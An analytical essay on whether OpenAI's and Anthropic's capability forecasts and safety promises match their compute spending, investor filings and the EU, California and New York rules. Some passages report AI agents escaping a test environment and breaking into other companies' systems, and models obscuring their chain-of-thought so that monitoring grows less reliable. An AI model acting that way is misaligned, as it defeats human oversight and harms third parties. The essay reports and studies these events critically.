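Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its evidence, calling its measurements preliminary and saying it expected research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest. But an outsider should still enter this target in a claim table as "met, by the developer's own definition", and give it less weight in judging OpenAI's accuracy than a result graded by someone else. Epoch AI's November tests were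 independent, and no model met the group's standard for employees, but that standard is higher than the one an intern has to meet.

The same problem will arise in 2028 unless OpenAI defines "automated researcher" in advance. "Fully automated" and "under human supervision" could describe the same system if people only set its goals and review its results, but very different systems if people correct the work every few hours. OpenAI could publish a list of research projects, the success rate it requires and the number of interventions it allows, and have outsiders grade the results. Altman said in the livestream that setting this goal and defining what it meant was more useful than trying to define AGI.

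### An automated researcher and an unsolved safety problem

In the September post, OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones. It added that nobody can assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

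In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he strongly expected AI progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He also believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki also announced the 2028 target, so the target and these claims come from the same person as well as the same company.

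Paraphrases of the essay can make the conflict look sharper than it is. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, says Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement in a few years. He wrote that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into" recursive self-improvement, and that the systems of the next few years would increasingly drive their own development. He gave no date for full self-improvement, so a claim table should not contain one.

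The claims are consistent, because a company can lack a solution in 2026 and plan to have one by 2028. OpenAI also has two good replies to the charge that the combination is reckless. First, it has promised to slow or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, so the target is conditional on safety. Second, the problem it has not solved is full recursive self-improvement, which differs from an automated researcher that people supervise.

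The second reply is right about the definitions, and it suggests a sensible plan. OpenAI would first make its safeguards good enough for a supervised AI researcher, then build the researcher, then use it to help solve alignment, and only after that pursue full self-improvement. OpenAI supports this reading when it writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. The plan works only if enough time passes between the researcher's arrival and full self-improvement. OpenAI gives no estimate of that time, and a researcher that improves AI would tend to shorten it.

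The plan also requires that people can supervise the researcher, and Pachocki's essay makes that harder to believe. To check its alignment methods, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. In October 2025 Pachocki called this promising but somewhat fragile. In September 2026 he reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it out. He still hoped to improve the method and combine it with monitoring of models' internal activity.

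In the little more than ten months between the livestream and the essay, OpenAI announced that it had met its capability target on time, while one of its most important safety tools became less reliable. If the 2028 target depends on safety, the bad news about monitoring should have made meeting it less likely, other things being equal, but OpenAI kept the date. Good news about capabilities could have offset this, but OpenAI gave no probabilities that would show whether it did.

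A short calculation shows how much confidence in safety the target requires. Let R be the arrival of the researcher by March 2028, and S be OpenAI's judgment, by then, that it is safe enough to build. If OpenAI keeps its promise to hold back otherwise, R cannot happen without S, and

P(R) = P(R | S) × P(S).

Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of building the researcher in time if safety does not hold it back. P(S) then has to be about 71 percent (0.5/0.7) if "plausible" means that the target is 50 percent likely overall, but only about 14 percent if it means 10 percent. Neither figure contradicts OpenAI's statement that it can't assume safety will keep pace, but 71 percent is high for a company whose chief scientist thinks nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

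Kahn raises a different objection, that Pachocki's case for self-improvement is circular. Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world needs them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn reads this as proposing more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Defenders could gain more from a new model than attackers do, so the argument is not strictly circular. But that advantage depends on the new model being well aligned, and Pachocki thinks developers can't yet verify alignment well enough.

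Pachocki also writes that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right collective choice, while OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement to stay at the frontier. As with Amodei, this is compatible with wanting everyone to slow down together. However, Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Because this commitment is unilateral, competitors' behavior would not excuse OpenAI from keeping it.

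### What would make OpenAI hold back

The reply that the 2028 target is conditional depends on how well the condition is defined. In its post, OpenAI promises to respond appropriately if it finds that going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Pachocki's promise applies "as needed". Neither document gives a test result, date or safety milestone that would force OpenAI to delay the automated researcher, and in both cases OpenAI decides whether the condition has been met.

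OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is the most obvious place for a clearer trigger. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk while it worked out more safeguards. OpenAI could state in advance where the 2028 researcher would fall on the framework's scale for AI self-improvement, which it did not do in the September post. If the researcher would count as Critical, OpenAI would need the required safeguards before it could meet the target, so it should also give a date or probability for those safeguards.

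OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that people can disagree about whether a developer kept a commitment even when the threshold is clear. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. By August 18, Forlini reports, the company had determined that Astra was Critical. Yet OpenAI began releasing the model only days before the September 6 posts. OpenAI may still have kept its commitment, because a pause was meant to allow time for more safeguards, and the company may have put enough in place. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which safeguards led OpenAI to end the pause and who decided that they were sufficient.

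OpenAI has one much more precise rule, for individual training runs. Its new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. The rule specifies a trigger, a time limit and a required action. A similar rule for the 2028 target might require OpenAI to stop making its research agents more autonomous if monitors caught less than a stated share of deliberately planted misbehavior. Given Pachocki's concerns, that would be a more informative safety milestone than a promise to respond appropriately.

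### The training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence of how it applies its promises. In July, its AI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure on July 20. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

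OpenAI told reporters that the new protections required a lot of engineering work and estimated that they would add an average of 20 percent to the compute needed for parts of training. Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of AI development over safety concerns.

But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that other research and product work continued during the pause. The pause also came after the agents had broken into other companies' systems. The condition on the 2028 target would require OpenAI to stop before a serious incident, perhaps for much longer than two weeks, and based on evidence that its own staff might dispute.

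OpenAI's decision to put its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold is better evidence for this kind of restraint. On August 18 those runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Holding back a large run until smaller ones show that the protections work is close to what Pachocki promises. To judge how much restraint OpenAI showed, outsiders would need to know when each run was originally due to start, when it did start, and what evidence OpenAI relied on to let it go ahead.

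### Where the compute went

OpenAI also published figures on how its compute allocation changed after it restricted Astra on August 7. Over the following week, compute allocated to models in Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 percent, while compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

These percentages are enough to work out the approximate shares. If Astra-class models had *A* units of compute before August 7 and other models had *O*, then

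0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. The table sets the total before the change at 100.

| Models | Before the new restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total compute for the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed therefore fell by only about 2 percent. Someone watching OpenAI's total use of chips or electricity would hardly have noticed the restriction, although it cut the affected models' compute by more than half. OpenAI similarly writes that compute freed by new controls will naturally go to other uses.

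Whether this undermines a slowdown depends on what researchers used the other models for. If they used them to develop methods they could later apply to Astra, the restriction may have delayed progress much less than the 59 percent fall suggests. If they used the models to improve monitoring, moving the compute may have been better for safety than leaving it idle. OpenAI reports only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to models without the restrictions.

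Even compute that stays with a restricted model can be used for different purposes. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. A promise to stop all training on a dangerous model could therefore prevent useful safety work. If the promise covered only capability training, someone would have to distinguish that training from safety work.

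A promise by OpenAI to slow down would be checkable only if it specified which models and kinds of training it covers, how long the restrictions last, and what researchers may do with the freed compute. OpenAI could, for example, commit to spending half that compute on alignment and monitoring, and publish the chip-hours each quarter. In the week after August 7, half the compute taken from Astra-class models would have been about 7.5 percent of the total in the table. Unlike the Superalignment pledge, this commitment would have a defined quantity and a reporting date, and an outside auditor could confirm the figures without publishing details of individual experiments.

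## Compute purchases and investor filings as evidence of what a developer expects

Publishing a bold forecast costs a developer nothing, but buying compute for future years is expensive. The developer has to sign the contracts a year or two before it knows how much compute it will need, and it loses money if it guesses wrong. Outsiders can therefore reasonably ask whether its purchases match its forecasts.

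### Patel's challenge to Amodei

In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether Anthropic's compute purchases fit Amodei's forecast. Amodei had a hunch, at about 50/50, that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, was one to three years away. Patel replied that such AI would be worth trillions of dollars a year, yet Amodei had described Anthropic as buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought that caution made more sense for somebody who expected slower progress.

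Amodei answered that he was less sure about when the AI would earn money than about when it would exist. Large companies have to put new software through legal and security checks, and a drug invented by AI would still need trials and factories. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the AI itself, or conceivably five.

Amodei then gave rough figures. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year in expectation of that growth and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He preferred to buy an amount that would pay off in fairly optimistic cases, even though it would be too little to serve the full tenfold growth.

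The $800 billion example overstates the danger, because it assumes that the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei imagined a company that spends $100 billion on compute and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $667 billion of compute, which $800 billion of revenue would still cover. But his main point holds, because if the growth came a year late, the company would have only about $100 billion of revenue to pay for that compute.

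### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one and can't return the rest. Let *c* be the cost of a unit of compute, *r* the revenue it brings in if a customer wants it, and F(Q) the probability that demand is below Q units. The last unit ordered always costs *c*, but it earns *r* only if demand is high enough. Expected profit is greatest when the two balance:

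r × (1 − F(Q)) = c, so F(Q) = (r − c)/r.

In Amodei's example, *r* is 1.5*c*, so the company should buy up to the 33rd percentile of demand, which means buying another unit only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of selling. A 50 percent chance of powerful AI would not justify buying compute that only revenue from powerful AI could pay for, even if that revenue followed immediately.

Suppose a company's median forecast for its annual revenue is $1 trillion, with a 16 percent chance of less than $250 billion, the level Anthropic would have reached by growing fivefold a year for two years. If the forecast follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that grow by multiplication, its 33rd percentile is about $550 billion. Earning that much would require about $370 billion of compute a year. Amodei's preference for supporting "hundreds of billions, not trillions" is therefore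 consistent with a median forecast as bold as $1 trillion.

The same purchase is also consistent with a more modest forecast. A company with a median forecast of $600 billion in demand and a 16 percent chance of less than $490 billion would buy the same amount. Patel similarly told Amodei that his position seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Someone who knows a company's compute purchase and margins can estimate one point on its forecast of demand, but not the median or when the company expects the capability.

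Even that one point depends on what surplus compute is worth and whether the company can buy more at short notice. If surplus compute is worth *s* per unit, the rule becomes (r − c)/(r − s). If surplus compute is worthless but the company can buy extra later at a price *e* between *c* and *r*, the rule becomes (e − c)/e.

| Assumption | Percentile of demand to buy up to |
|---|---|
| r = 1.5c; surplus compute is worthless | 33rd |
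| r = 1.5c; surplus compute is worth half its cost | 50th |
| r = 1.5c; surplus compute is worth 80% of its cost | 71st |
| r = 1.5c; extra compute is available later at 1.25c | 20th |

Patel's best objection was that surplus compute would still be useful: geniuses that customers didn't want could start their own companies or work on AI research. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, and asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. He also noted that a company without revenue could not raise money or buy compute for the next year. This is a good answer for a company that has to pay its bills in cash, but it is weaker for one that expects AI to speed up its own research dramatically. Such a company should value surplus compute more, though neither Patel nor Amodei estimated how much more.

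The risk of bankruptcy reduces the purchase further. Suppose the company has reserves *W* and would lose an additional amount *K* if it failed, on top of the trading loss. It fails if its loss exceeds its reserves, and the best purchase satisfies

F(Q) = (r − c)/r − (Kc/r²) × f((cQ − W)/r),

where *f* is the probability density of demand. The subtracted term can't be negative, so a company that fears ruin never buys more than one that doesn't. With reserves of $130 billion, the company that bought $370 billion of compute could survive a year in which revenue was $250 billion. It could not survive one in which revenue was $100 billion. To be safe in that case, it would have to buy no more than $230 billion.

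Amodei's reply therefore passes the test. He also said it was hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, a prediction that outsiders can check later.

### What Anthropic has bought

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary with which contracts they include. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases. A week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported $895.4 billion from an amended version of the same filing. A claim table should record the date of each total and the contracts it includes.

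The total looks less extreme when spread over time. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes more than $530 billion of the spending as covering the next eight to ten years. If the whole $895.4 billion covers a similar period, it averages $90 billion to $112 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and had grown 47 percent in three months. Another quarter of the same growth would bring the annual rate to about $100 billion.

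These purchases require continued growth, but not a "country of geniuses." At Amodei's ratio, they would support revenue of about $135 billion to $170 billion a year. If Anthropic expected revenue of $1 trillion in 2029, it would need several times as much compute. Because lead times are one to two years, it would have to order most of that compute in 2027 or 2028. Its orders in those years will be better evidence of its expectations than the present total is.

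The split between spending on research and on serving customers may be more informative. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company that expected its current models to stay competitive would be unlikely to spend four times as much on developing their successors as on running them. Kahn also reports that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, but the two spending figures add up to 74 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's statement and the spending figures probably cover different categories of cost. The newsvendor rule would put the purchase at about the 26th percentile of demand based on the spending figures, and at or above the 50th based on Anthropic's statement.

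Amodei told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. The third quarter of 2026 may be an exception. Anthropic swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic bought that compute because it had ordered too little in advance, it made a loss by underestimating demand.

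Contract terms also affect how much a developer must pay and when. InterCapital's investor blog post *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract between Anthropic and SpaceX worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's firm obligation is closer to $4 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that interest on the notes compounds instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion.

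### OpenAI's commitments and revenue forecasts

OpenAI's planned spending is larger relative to its revenue. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, and was forecasting revenue of more than $280 billion that year.

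The two figures cover different periods, so the second may not be a cut, even though it is less than half the first. OpenAI could spend $600 billion by the end of 2030 and the other $800 billion over the following three years. Spending in those three years would average about $270 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030. Without a yearly schedule, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI reduced its plans or only described a shorter part of them.

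The revenue forecast is easier to compare with the spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion, from accounts that journalists obtained before any public filing. To reach the forecast $280 billion in 2030, revenue would have to grow about 85 percent a year. At that rate, revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total about $580 billion, slightly less than the planned spending on compute alone.

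Even if its forecast came true, OpenAI would still need outside money to pay its staff and other costs. The plan makes sense only if compute bought by 2030 helps produce much larger revenue afterwards. The spending therefore suggests that OpenAI expects such growth, or at least is confident that investors do.

The plan is harder to connect with OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose revenue in 2030 would be $1 trillion if OpenAI met the target and $200 billion if it didn't. A probability-weighted forecast of $280 billion would then imply a 10 percent chance of meeting the target, at the bottom of the range for "plausible". But if the extra revenue arrived three years after the capability, the same forecast would be compatible with near certainty that OpenAI would meet the target. As with Anthropic, inferring a capability date from the financial figures requires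 an assumption about this lag.

### Why training compute is a weak guide to capability

Working directly from hardware might avoid the uncertainty about revenue, but the size of the training run that a developer's data centers will allow in 2027 may not show how capable the model will be. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 4 post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high.

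The word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more, as the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The statement is also compatible with what Anthropic said in March 2025, as recorded by Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and that future models would be much bigger. A model can be much bigger than Sonnet 3.7 and still fall below 10²⁶.

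A data center's size is weak evidence about any single model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has 500,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days. In 2025 Anthropic projected that training one frontier model would take a cluster of about five gigawatts by 2027. That cluster would finish the same run in about eleven hours. The apparent tension between this projection and a forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 therefore matters less than it seemed to, at least for training. Running millions of copies would still take a great deal of hardware.

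The same number of chips can also fit different dates, because it is uncertain how fast algorithms will improve. Suppose a capability would take 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms, and a developer's largest run stays at 10²⁶. The developer would reach the capability in about 4.2 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about 2.6 years if they become six times as efficient each year.

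Data centers still carry some information, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Tripling research compute would then speed up progress by about 64 percent with no change in labor. Tadepalli argues that accounting for growth in research compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than 50 percent. The split is uncertain because a company has good reason to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive.

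Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Crediting such a gain entirely to algorithms would understate the role of compute, though Davidson suspects the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months.

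Anyone using data centers to check a developer's forecasts should find out how much compute the developer gives to research and express the resulting capability date as a wide range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Publishing these figures regularly would help more than another estimate of a building's electricity use.

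Kaplan's post also discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ a lot in ability.

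### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic also described its expectations to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It submitted a confidential draft to US regulators on June 1, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and published the filing on October 26. The cover states the company's public benefit purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic must balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore could not easily overrule a decision to slow down, although nothing on the cover requires Anthropic to slow down.

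Kahn also quotes Anthropic as writing that, to meet its compute commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", and that "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". A declining growth rate can be consistent with Amodei's prediction of trillions in revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. Growth could slow to about 2.3 times a year, and Anthropic alone would still reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2029.

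The clearest tension concerns automated research. In his commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without it. But in September, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement only where humans do not oversee it.

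These positions can fit together if the business plan means AI doing much of the research under human supervision, and the speed limits apply only to systems that no longer need that supervision. The claim about rivals is also conditional, since Anthropic would not fall behind by obeying a law that slowed every developer. But investors and legislators are hearing about futures that can't both happen in full. The probability that Anthropic fully closes the loop by the end of 2028 and the probability that a speed limit prevents it from doing so can't add up to more than 1. Anthropic has published neither probability, and the first thing to ask for would be a precise definition of "closing the loop."

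Commentators differ on how the filing covers catastrophic risk. 虎嗅网 counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, autonomous behavior and recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both may be right, because a filing can list many hazards without discussing any of them at length. Still, the filing contrasts strikingly with Amodei's September essay, in which he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

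The list of risks is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. Suppose 99 percent of companies that take a risk seriously would list it, and so would 90 percent of those that don't. A reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a company took the risk seriously would raise that to only about 22 percent after seeing it in the prospectus. For the same reason, a mild description of a serious danger is more informative than the fact that it was listed, since a defensive lawyer would usually prefer stronger wording. Statements about strategy and market size have the opposite bias, because a company selling shares wants them to sound attractive.

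The filing was also amended in November. Rijo reports that the amendment added text on AI safety, so anyone using the filing in a comparison has to say which version they used.

### The proposals on pace and what they would cost

Amodei argued in his September essay that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. In his November essay, he outlined legislation based on this argument that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

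*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2. If that model counts as "much stronger" under the waiting rule, a 60-to-90-day wait would last until sometime between the end of December and the end of February. That would use up much of the time before "early 2027", when Anthropic considers automated research plausible. Amodei says the company has taken first steps towards following his principles voluntarily, so an outsider could ask Anthropic whether it is already observing such a wait.

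According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic will take on embedded evaluators unilaterally but expects the rest of the slowdown to cover the whole industry. The September essay takes the same position, so Anthropic has been consistent with investors and the public on this point. Critics dispute the position itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years and an international agreement. This argument challenges Amodei's judgment but isn't evidence that he contradicts himself.

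Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discusses the September essay alongside Anthropic's preparations to sell shares and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for a slowdown. A limit on all developers could help it keep that lead. But Anthropic is committed to much of its compute spending regardless of its sales, so it also has an unusual amount to lose if progress slows and customers spend less.

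In February, Amodei told Patel that a company that bought too much compute would go bankrupt if revenue came a year late. In September, he proposed a slowdown that might well delay revenue by a year or two. The two statements are consistent only if Anthropic has bought compute cautiously enough to survive that delay.

Going by its published figures, Anthropic could probably afford a slowdown. If a slowdown held revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year while compute payments averaged $90 billion to $112 billion, Anthropic would be short by $22 billion to $44 billion a year, before staff and other costs. 虎嗅网 puts its cash in mid-2026 at about $132 billion, enough to cover that gap for three to six years. The margin would be thinner if payments rose steeply or customers left, and Kahn notes that many can leave with little or no notice. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion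 of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a slowdown that hurt sales could also reduce the funding Anthropic would need to get through it.

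## Legal duties to publish forecasts and safety plans and to keep them accurate

US law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its large financial commitments, so Anthropic had to disclose its compute contracts. Developers published most of the other documents in a claim table voluntarily. The European Union and several US states now require some of these documents. Of the rules compared below, only the European ones call for a forecast of capabilities.

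| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Dated capability estimate | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Required | Summaries, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Framework, reasons for material changes, a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
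| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not required | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### The European Code's timeline estimates

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission describes it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

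The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Signatories must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

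For each tier, the signatory's framework must describe in general terms the safeguards that a model in that tier would need. For each risk, it must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Models for internal use count, because the estimate is of when the company will have such a model, not when it will release one.

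The framework doesn't have to give dates for the safeguards, but in effect they are due before a model reaches the tier that requires them. Under another rule, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must act in advance if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.

Suppose a developer estimates in January 2027 that it has a 5 percent chance of reaching its next cyberattack tier by the end of March, 20 percent by the end of June and 50 percent by the end of December. Models in that tier need a security upgrade that takes nine months. If the developer starts the upgrade immediately, it will finish at the end of September. If the probability rises steadily between June and December, the developer has about a 35 percent chance of reaching the tier before then and having to stop work on a model until the upgrade is ready.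 To reduce that chance to 5 percent, it would have had to start by the end of June 2026. The estimate and the safeguards are still consistent, because the developer could accept the delay, but its forecasts of later capabilities should then allow for it.

A checker can find part of the safeguard schedule in the Model Report, which signatories must prepare before releasing a model. The report must describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. A claim of low risk that depends on limited capabilities, like the one about Anthropic's models in July 2026, would need such a condition.

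Most of this goes only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and normally the Model Report by the time they release the model. They have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The chapter doesn't specifically require the public summary to include the timeline estimates. METR has published an example framework with a section for these estimates, but a developer could fill in that section and still leave it out of the public version.

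The AI Office can therefore run a check that outsiders often can't. The drafters worried about the office's capacity, writing that nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The office would need foresight expertise to judge whether an estimate is realistic, but much less to notice that a safeguard will take longer than the estimate allows.

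A missed date would not by itself break the rules, because the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change. But Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. None of the ten is a forecast or a schedule, so a developer could obey the law without giving outsiders any dates to compare.

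A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that the justification doesn't have to list what changed. The European Code requires slightly more, a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but it doesn't require a complete list of changes either.

Outsiders also need to know which document is the legal framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu notes that its promise of a changelog within 30 days follows California's wording almost exactly. If Anthropic relies on that document to satisfy the law, missing a date that appears only in its roadmap would probably not violate the duty to comply with its framework.

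More broadly, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but that is far from enough for a violation. For example, Anthropic gave two dates for the same security project because of a harmless typo. The case would be much stronger if a company told the public that its safeguards would be ready before a dangerous capability, while its internal schedule had them ready six months after the capability. The state would probably need documents or a tip from inside the company to discover this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB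 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation.

Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The lack of public access is an important gap because Anthropic thinks misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than outside it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed assessments of these risks from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.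 Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 revenue, so bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter it more than the penalty.

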